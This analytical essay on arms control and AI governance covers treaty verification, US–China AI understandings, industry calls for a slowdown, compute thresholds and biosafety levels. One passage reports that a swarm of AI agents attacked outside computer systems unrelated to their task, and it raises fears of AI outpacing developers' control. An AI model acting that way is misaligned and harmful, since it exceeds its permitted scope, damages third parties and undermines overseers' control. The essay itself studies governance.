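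Rivals can sincerely agree to a limit and still break it if it is impractical to follow. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. But a submarine has no room for another crew and is an easy target on the surface, and the rule collapsed in the Second World War.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that an agreement's legal status has almost no bearing on whether states keep it, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters far more. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that they would no longer consider themselves bound by the 1925 gas protocol if an enemy broke it. This was a repeated game in which the penalty for a violation was the end of mutual restraint.

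The weak part of the scheme is "horribleness", which is hard to measure except by looking at which weapons states have banned. Scharre and Lamberth concede this problem in the case of lasers that cause permanent blindness, where they find it unclear why blinding a soldier should be worse than killing one. Military value is easier to measure, and it also explains why many successful bans cover weapons that were not very useful, a pattern that arms control sceptics have also noticed.

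### Uncertainty as an opening

Rivals seldom agree on limits, even when both would benefit. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only a little more frequent than wars between states. The count is generous because it includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

She argues that agreements become more likely when political change inside one country makes its rivals less confident about its incentives. The change may be a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, and it doesn't have to be for the better. Uncertainty is greatest when a state sees a fifty-fifty chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat.

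From there Vaynman describes two paths. On the "hedging" path, states that trusted each other and relied on an informal understanding become less sure of each other and put that understanding in writing, with light reporting. On the "risking" path, states that had expected each other to cheat begin to think cooperation might be possible, and try it under intrusive inspection. One drawback of inspection is that it can expose their military weaknesses.

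The assurance game above roughly illustrates the second path, though it is not her model. A state that puts *p* at 0.1 will race. Suppose a change of leader in the rival capital lifts *p* to 0.45, which is still too low for the state to hold back on a promise alone. Inspectors who catch cheating early would let a state whose rival cheats keep 0.8 instead of 0, but inspection takes 0.3 from the payoff in money and exposed secrets, whether or not the rival cheats. Restraint then averages 1.49 with inspection and 1.35 without it, while racing averages 1.45. At *p* = 0.9, restraint has a higher average payoff without inspection.

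Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's troubles, including the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over how much verification to demand, because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to comply. The two governments signed the treaty that December.

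The case fits Vaynman's argument, but it also has a simpler explanation. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, so Soviet interests had changed along with American beliefs about them. Vaynman also studies Israel and Egypt, and India and Pakistan, so her evidence does not rest on Gorbachev alone. But if volatility makes agreements possible, a further change of government can presumably bring in leaders who don't want them. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 under a president who was hostile to inherited agreements in general.

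### Do states only sign what they would have done anyway?

Scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states keep most of their treaty promises and that punishment seldom explains why. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose undemanding ones. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done without it. High compliance with shallow agreements is weak evidence that treaties change behaviour. Canada, for example, probably would not have built a bomb even if it had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Deep agreements give members more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

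One reply comes from the assurance game, in which what a state would have done without a treaty depends on what it expects other states to do. Suppose two neighbours would each build the bomb out of fear, but hold back once a treaty removes that fear. Both will comply without any enforcement. An observer would call the treaty shallow, although both would have built the bomb without it. Easy compliance therefore doesn't show whether a treaty had no effect or a large one.

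A second reply to the selection problem is statistical. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how inclined each state was to make treaty commitments in general and adjusted for it. They found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The adjustment cannot capture private intentions, so it only reduces the selection problem.

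Some agreements were also deep. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, many of them nearly new. Downs and his colleagues could easily accept that case, since the treaty came with the most intrusive inspections the superpowers had yet agreed to. Their argument is therefore best read as a warning about agreements that require little of states. Vaynman assumes that mutual restraint can bring gains and asks when states achieve them.

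### Firms, governments and disasters

Firms differ from states in that a government can limit them without their consent. In the payoff table, a fine of 2 for racing alone cuts T from 4 to 2 and turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But the government has to want the rule enough to overcome the industry's resistance, which in banking has usually happened only after a disaster.

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for several days, and by June Congress had passed the Banking Act. The act separated ordinary banking from securities dealing and created federal deposit insurance, which the American Bankers Association had fought hard and Roosevelt distrusted. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

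The same sequence followed the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Lawmakers and regulators then agreed to the kind of rules that banks had resisted for years. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required regular stress tests for large banks. That year the Basel Committee also agreed to raise the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent.

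A crisis makes the danger vivid to voters, weakens the industry's standing and gives legislators a reason to act on existing proposals. The effect wears off. Congress repealed the separation of banking and securities dealing in 1999, and in 2018 it exempted many mid-sized banks from the strictest of the post-2008 rules. One of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023, and people still dispute how much the exemption contributed. A disaster is not always necessary. The biologists who paused their work before Asilomar acted on a hazard that had hurt nobody. But there were few of them, and they were giving up some months of research rather than a market.

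### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, and they seem to want the same thing on some points. President Trump and President Xi talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, to meet next in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both items appear in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) and in the White House fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

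Both governments therefore put the channel in writing, but it does not limit what either of them builds. The next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, came closer to setting a limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work in practice. Vaynman counts only written agreements that spell out the rules, so her data would not include an understanding this vague.

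Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Downs and his colleagues would call that a shallow agreement, one in which neither side gives up anything it had planned. It may still be useful. Two opposing generals might each hand decisions to a machine only out of fear that the other's machines will decide faster, which would put them in an assurance game. The presidents' words could help them if each side had reason to believe the other.

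The United States and China have less shared interest in slowing AI development. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes Trump as having repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must develop under human control. A president who thinks the danger is small and expects to win will put the race ahead of mutual restraint. US policy is consistent with that priority. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

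China has the opposite worry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. To Beijing, this could look a lot like the Baruch Plan. The kind of limit matters, because a ceiling on capability would let China catch up, whereas an equal limit on the speed of progress would preserve the gap. A defender of the export controls could answer that they give Beijing a reason to negotiate, and that a government does not need parity to fear losing control of its own systems. The second point is stronger, but it holds only if both governments believe the danger is real.

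### Companies that ask to be slowed down

Some of the people who build frontier models say they see a danger that justifies limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first is that, since about summer 2026, AI has been doing more and more of the work of building its successors, so capabilities could grow faster than developers' ability to control them. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

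He proposes three steps that would not stop training. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic has committed to doing on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably on the same day. Their support does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a company in either can agree publicly without giving anything up. Senior staff at several laboratories had written in July of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, but a company would feel that pressure in both games. The gains from defecting are large.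 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it. Moscow made a similar complaint in 1946. The Trump administration did too when AI companies sought an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, calling the request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such critics may be right that a limit would benefit the leader but wrong about the danger, since the leader may sincerely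 want a limit that also suits it.

Companies also face a legal obstacle that states do not. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the executives' statements amounted to an agreement among competitors to slow down, which would reduce what customers get for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Mutual restraint among sellers is suspect under antitrust law because it usually harms customers. Amodei argues that in this case a race would also harm people outside the market, and he had asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them.

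The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Congress has passed none of the bills before it. The bankers of 1933 got a statute within about three months of the national bank closure, but by then thousands of banks had failed. On 29 September the White House brought six companies together to sign a one-page accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". Basu presents it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

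## Clear boundaries: telling the forbidden from the permitted

Even if two governments would both rather hold back than race, they have to agree on what counts as holding back. The Biological Weapons Convention defines it by purpose, which an inspector cannot see. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine may be identical to one that grows them for a weapon, and the Soviet Union hid much of its secret programme inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. New START instead capped deployed warheads, and inspectors could count the warheads on the missiles they chose to open.

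A clear boundary meets three conditions. The rule must be precise enough that people who know all the facts of a case agree on whether it breaks the rule. Outsiders must be able to find out those facts. The rule must also keep tracking the danger as the technology changes. A rule can meet some of these conditions but not others. The 8 percent capital requirement was precise, and supervisors could check it in a bank's books, but it did not track the risk that made Northern Rock fail. A ban on "destabilising" weapons would track the danger rather well but settle hardly any disputes.

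### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that AI is dual-use doesn't help much in judging whether states can limit it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces the dual-use label with two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. It has four attributes:

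- Physical characteristics. A battleship has armour and large guns that a freighter lacks, while a dangerous microbe is too small to see.
- Development pathway. Military and civilian programmes may use the same equipment until a late stage, or need different factories from the start.
- Deployment. Armed forces may keep and handle the technology in ways that civilians do not.
- Conversion speed. The longer it takes to turn a civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

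Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. When a technology is widely used, inspectors who visit a site to check on it may also learn about other weapons based there, factories that would matter in a war, or trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. For example, only a few specialised military units have chemical weapons, but the chemical industry supplies most of the economy.

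States need more inspection to verify each other's compliance when distinguishability is low, but they are less willing to allow it when integration is high. Combining the two scales gives four predictions, which the table compares with the historical record.

| Combination | Prediction | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Best prospects, with many workable ways of checking | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements on both |
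| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Possible, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Possible, if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | 16, including warships, aircraft and artillery | Agreements on all, three of them imposed on defeated states |
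| Hard to tell apart, many uses | A "dead zone" in which states reject nearly every option | 5: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They found 24 technologies, which make 29 episodes because some changed so much that they count more than once. For each episode, they scored the technology on the two scales, looked for agreements and failed negotiations, and searched the historical record for signs that officials worried about the predicted problem. *Dual Use Deception* grades 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support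 and five as neutral.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because the same researchers scored the technologies and judged the fit. The two middle predictions are also so loose that early rockets, which produced no agreement, and nuclear technology, which produced a very intrusive one, both count as strong support for the same hypothesis. In the dead zone, motor vehicles are weak evidence, because no government seriously tried to limit pickup trucks with guns on the back. And since the Biological Weapons Convention exists, the dead zone seems to rule out only verified agreements, not all agreements. The most informative cases are technologies that moved from one combination to another while the same two superpowers were negotiating.

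### Missiles, satellites and warships

In the early 1960s a space rocket was usually a missile with a different payload. The Soviet R-7 first flew as an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik into orbit that October. America's Mercury astronauts rode into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. Both countries launched missiles and space rockets from similar above-ground pads.

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. A state could have cheated by stockpiling "space rockets" and converting them later, so the American plan also closely monitored civilian space programmes. Each side would declare its factories for missiles and space boosters, announce production plans and launches, explain what each booster was for, and let observers examine it before it flew. American satellites had found the main Soviet space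 facilities by 1962, but intelligence analysts could not distinguish them from the missile force because the two programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials had also privately decided that they did not want foreigners in some of their own plants, since a visit might reveal how American warheads worked.

The two kinds of rocket then became less alike, for reasons unrelated to any treaty. Missiles had to survive an attack and fire at short notice, so the superpowers moved them into hardened silos at remote sites, and later onto mobile launchers. Space rockets had to lift heavier loads, so they grew larger. They kept their liquid fuel and took off from well-known pads after days of preparation. By 1971, US analysts preparing an intelligence estimate could easily tell the two programmes apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections,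 and the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 limited missile launchers, relying on national technical means alone for verification.

Satellites had also improved, but they had located the Soviet facilities years before the agreements, so this cannot fully explain the change. Parity is a stronger alternative explanation. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that Moscow expected to catch up, so it might well have refused even if nobody could have mistaken a space rocket for a missile. The divergence between the two technologies explains why the later treaties could do without inspectors better than it explains why Moscow rejected the 1964 freeze.

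Military and civilian uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did one job each, and analysts could often identify it from the orbit and radio signals. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials were content to monitor that ban with their own intelligence. In the 1970s manned spaceflight turned to space stations, which made manoeuvring and docking in orbit routine. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. Around the same time, armies and businesses came to depend on satellites.

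The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without reaching an agreement. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle but could not easily prove harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive information. Bad relations alone cannot explain the failures, because the same governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. But Reagan also wanted to develop missile defences in space, which a strict ban might have hampered, so his administration had a reason to call such a ban unverifiable.

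Arms treaties can rely less on inspectors when the weapons they limit are easy to recognise. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped five powers' total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, and limited each battleship to 35,000 tons. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller ships. Neither treaty provided for inspection, but warships took years to build, often in plain sight, and their guns and armour made them hard to pass off as freighters.

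The treaties also separated a legal cruiser of 10,000 tons from an illegal one of 11,500, a difference much harder to see than that between a warship and a freighter. Vaynman and Volpe's scale measures whether outsiders can tell military from civilian, which is not always the distinction a treaty draws. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British dockyard discovered that she was well over the limit. Such small violations did little harm, because an extra 1,500 tons on one cruiser does not win a war. Legal ships built right up to the limit were a bigger problem. The 1922 treaty did not cap the number of cruisers, so the navies raced to build these "treaty cruisers".

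### Does AI fall in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe end by applying their theory to AI, where they expect "insurmountable challenges". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To verify a limit on military AI, states must be able to tell military systems from civilian ones.
2. The two will look alike, because any sign of the intended use is buried in the software.
3. Telling them apart will therefore require access to the systems' inner workings.
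4. Armed forces and businesses will use AI for so many things that this access would expose secrets far beyond the agreement.
5. States will refuse to grant it, so they will not reach a verifiable agreement.

The second and fourth premises are plausible for AI in general. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for an army, and an observer outside the building sees only a data centre. But the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the word "insurmountable" suggests, because none of the 24 technologies is quite like AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, production methods and technologies that only enable other weapons. Their online appendix scores some of the excluded technologies and places semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone. They also warn there against reading much into the absence of treaties on these technologies, since states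 had little to gain from limiting electricity or engines. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, which their own rules would have excluded, so their verdict on it is an extrapolation from weapons.

The first premise also concerns only limits on military AI. A government worried about losing control of a very capable model has no reason to care whether an army or a pharmaceutical company trained it, so it could propose a limit on every training run above a certain size. The INF Treaty similarly eliminated ground-launched missiles of certain ranges whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to tell the two apart. Such a broad rule also forbids harmless things, in this case whatever good the larger models would have done.

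*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the two scales to large training clusters and places them between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that draws a lot of power and needs cooling and fast internal connections, so outsiders can look for it. Less favourably, the same chips can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an operator can switch between these uses by loading different software.

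Nuclear plants posed a similar problem. An American official observed in 1967 that intelligence could often locate them, but that it was usually impossible to know what went on inside without inspection. States accepted inspectors anyway, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to low integration, since a visitor to a reactor learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. Daley points out that a visitor to a training cluster might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. A limit on training runs is easier to check than a limit on "military AI". Whether it escapes the dead zone depends on the trade-off between transparency and security, specifically whether inspectors can measure a run without learning this other information.

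The naval treaties suggest that a limit on compute may not require exact measurement. A training run 15 percent over the limit would probably produce only a slightly better model, so inspectors could rely on approximate measurements as long as they caught any run that was ten times too large.

### Limiting behaviour instead

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how others use a capability rather than who may have it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of gas in war but not its stockpiling. More recently, in April 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and later that year the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same. Countries can enforce such a rule without inspecting spacecraft, because a shattered satellite leaves debris that they can track.

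A limit on behaviour works only if the behaviour leaves traces that others can see. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military operations also limits behaviour, but a missile looks the same in flight whether an officer weighed the decision or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the main drawback, which is that states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a weapon whose first use is survivable, since the threat of retaliation can deter the second use and perhaps the first, but it may not be acceptable for the most capable AI. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy.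 Barnett therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training than to police the use.

His argument applies to models that could do catastrophic harm or help to build others that could. It gives no reason to prevent the training of a model whose worst likely use is fraud, where the ordinary approach of punishing the fraud makes more sense. Governments can limit training for the rare dangerous model and limit behaviour for everything else. They still need a way to identify the dangerous models before training starts, and at present the usual test is the amount of compute.

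### Compute thresholds in current law

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations above which a training run is subject to extra duties. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, ten thousand chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, and a hundred thousand would reach 10^26 in the same time.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, although it may contest the classification. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, starts at 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 as the threshold for reporting to the federal government,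 but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that American restrictions on outbound investment also use training-compute thresholds.

A company that crosses the EU or California threshold may continue training if it does the extra work required. This makes mistakes in setting the threshold less harmful than they would be in arms control. If the threshold is too low, some harmless developers spend time and money on the extra work, but the public can still use their models, which a ban at the same level would prevent.

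The thresholds are fairly precise boundaries, but developers can argue about what to include, such as when a company trains an existing model a little further or reuses parts of several. California's law deals with some of this by counting later fine-tuning. Outsiders cannot easily check the totals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European and American thresholds both relied on figures reported by developers, and that neither government had an independent technical way to verify them.

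### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years. After three years, a developer who stays just under a threshold of 10^26 operations can build a model that would have taken nearly 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. To keep covering models of the same capability, a government would have to lower the threshold to 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the threshold must fall by a factor of *r*^*t* over *t* years.

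Threefold a year is at the low end of current estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares an older figure from the research group Epoch AI (a halving every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei in 2025, and the estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold a year, "possibly even ten times or more". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend for each capability level to the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. Its average, which relies on subjective weights, implies that the compute needed halves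 every two months.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^26 operations can achieve after three years, in compute at the starting date | Threshold that would still catch the original capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4-fold | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^31 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The estimates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. The highest is for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. That is the relevant figure if the fear is that others will soon build a dangerous model below the threshold. But those who catch up can learn from the leaders, for example by training a small model on a large model's answers. If a treaty stopped everyone from building the large model, they would lose that help, and the threshold would probably erode more slowly than the historical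 trend suggests.

The size of the training run may matter as well. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research in which a few methods, whose benefit grows with scale, account for most of the measured progress. Such a method might double efficiency in a tiny experiment and multiply it a thousandfold in a huge run. If that finding holds, a rule that kept training runs small would also deny developers much of the gain from these methods.

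Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding by Cottier and colleagues that the price of running a model of a given quality may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. They also cite Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and about 3.2-fold on another. Such prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues arrived at their threefold figure by trying to remove both influences from the price data. The raw price figures should not go into the formula above, but they matter for regulation because they show how quickly a capability becomes affordable to nearly everyone once it exists, which no training threshold affects. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough for a consumer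 graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues propose raising the European threshold to 10^26 because the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months, a 64-fold increase over three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, including many no longer near the frontier. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the few most advanced developers, who may meet new dangers first, but a capability that is dangerous no matter how many people have it is a reason to lower the threshold. A single number cannot serve both aims for long. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for doing so.

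Barnett, who works at MIRI, sets out two conditions for a ceiling on training to work. Advanced models must need large clusters that governments can monitor, and any model that developers can train below the ceiling must be harmless. Better algorithms undermine both, because they make models trained below the ceiling more capable, and each time governments lower it in response, they have to find and monitor smaller clusters. In the worst case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3 × 10^21 in a year, about 30,000 times fewer than 10^26. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would close that gap in a little over nine years. At tenfold it would take four and a half years, and at sixtyfold two and a half. Assuming a constant rate is unreliable over so large a gap, particularly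 if the gains are smaller in small runs, but even at the slowest of these rates a treaty would remain useful for much less time than the NPT has.

Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the main threshold regimes in Europe, the United States and Britain attaches any duty to this use of compute. As an illustration, it suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute per answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would count the compute used for both training and answering. That would track capability more closely, but when training ends, a developer cannot know how long customers will let the model reason. Barnett is less worried about this use of compute, since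 dangerous amounts of extra reasoning might need large clusters that governments would already be monitoring.

A law could refer directly to capability, as the laboratories' own safety policies do, but capability can't be tested until a model exists. Daley accepts that compute is a weak measure and treats it as a warning sign that governments can observe early and should replace as the technology changes. Barnett would go further and restrict the research that makes thresholds obsolete. Officials would track the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. He concedes that this would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

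## Graded hazard levels: from laboratory containment to AI safety levels

Biosafety rules for laboratories grade danger directly, whereas compute thresholds use the size of a training run as a stand-in for it. Experts classify an organism by how much harm it could do, and each class comes with matching precautions. Under this approach, called graded containment, a school that grows yeast doesn't have to pay for an airlock, and a university that wants to study Ebola can find out in advance what it has to build. The approach works only if people can rank the hazard before the work starts and know which precautions will contain a hazard of that rank.

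### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, and most other countries have similar scales. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food in the laboratory, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning | Restricted access, gloves and eye protection, a ventilated cabinet for work that could spray droplets |
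| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium, which spreads through the air | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, a cabinet for all open work, respirators where necessary |
| 4 | Ebola virus, which is often fatal | A separate building or sealed zone, full-body suits with their own air supply or sealed glove cabinets, filtered exhaust air |

The level depends on the procedure as well as the organism. Hospital staff may examine a patient's sputum for tuberculosis at level 2, but growing the bacterium in quantity requires level 3, because this makes it much easier to inhale a dangerous dose. Assessors consider how easily the organism infects people, how ill it makes them, how it spreads, where the sample came from and what the researchers plan to do. If they lack data, the usual advice is to start with stricter precautions than may prove necessary.

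In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a manual that recommends a level for each well-known organism. The scientist in charge then assesses the particular experiment and chooses a level, which the institution's biosafety committee reviews. The manual binds a laboratory only where a grant condition or a law refers to it. A separate law requires registration, background checks and federal inspections for work with "select agents", several dozen of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins.

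An American company that takes no federal money and handles no select agents can fall outside both systems. In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose leading into a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse held an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and vials labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The gap is smaller in Britain because the Health and Safety Executive inspects both public and private laboratories.

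### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

The levels derive partly from rules that biologists wrote for their own work in the 1970s. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) begins its account in 1972, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*. The next step was to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, but Berg decided not to continue after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later, Herbert Boyer presented a method at a scientific meeting that made such experiments far easier and worked with DNA from any two organisms. Scientists at the meeting voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks.

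The academy formed a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on some of the experiments. Some scientists disagreed with the moratorium, but Grace reports that everyone complied. It lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

The NIH turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines in 1976. They graded both physical containment, from P1 to P4, and biological containment, the use of bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and others followed them voluntarily. In 1984 the CDC and the NIH published the first edition of their manual, with four similar levels for infectious organisms in general.

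By then the NIH had relaxed most of the original rules. In one of several tests, its scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. From 1978 the NIH lowered the required containment in steps, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on the research.

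Several conditions made compliance easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of the American ones depended on the NIH, so one agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened only in 1976. Scientists could test the feared hazards at modest cost, so the rules could loosen as evidence came in. Grace's list of factors that seemed to matter includes the cooperation of funders, the size of the field, and the prospect that legislators would otherwise step in.

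The episode is better evidence that scientists can agree on precautions and follow them than that those precautions would have prevented a catastrophe. No dangerous recombinant organism appeared, so nobody learned whether P4 containment would have held one.

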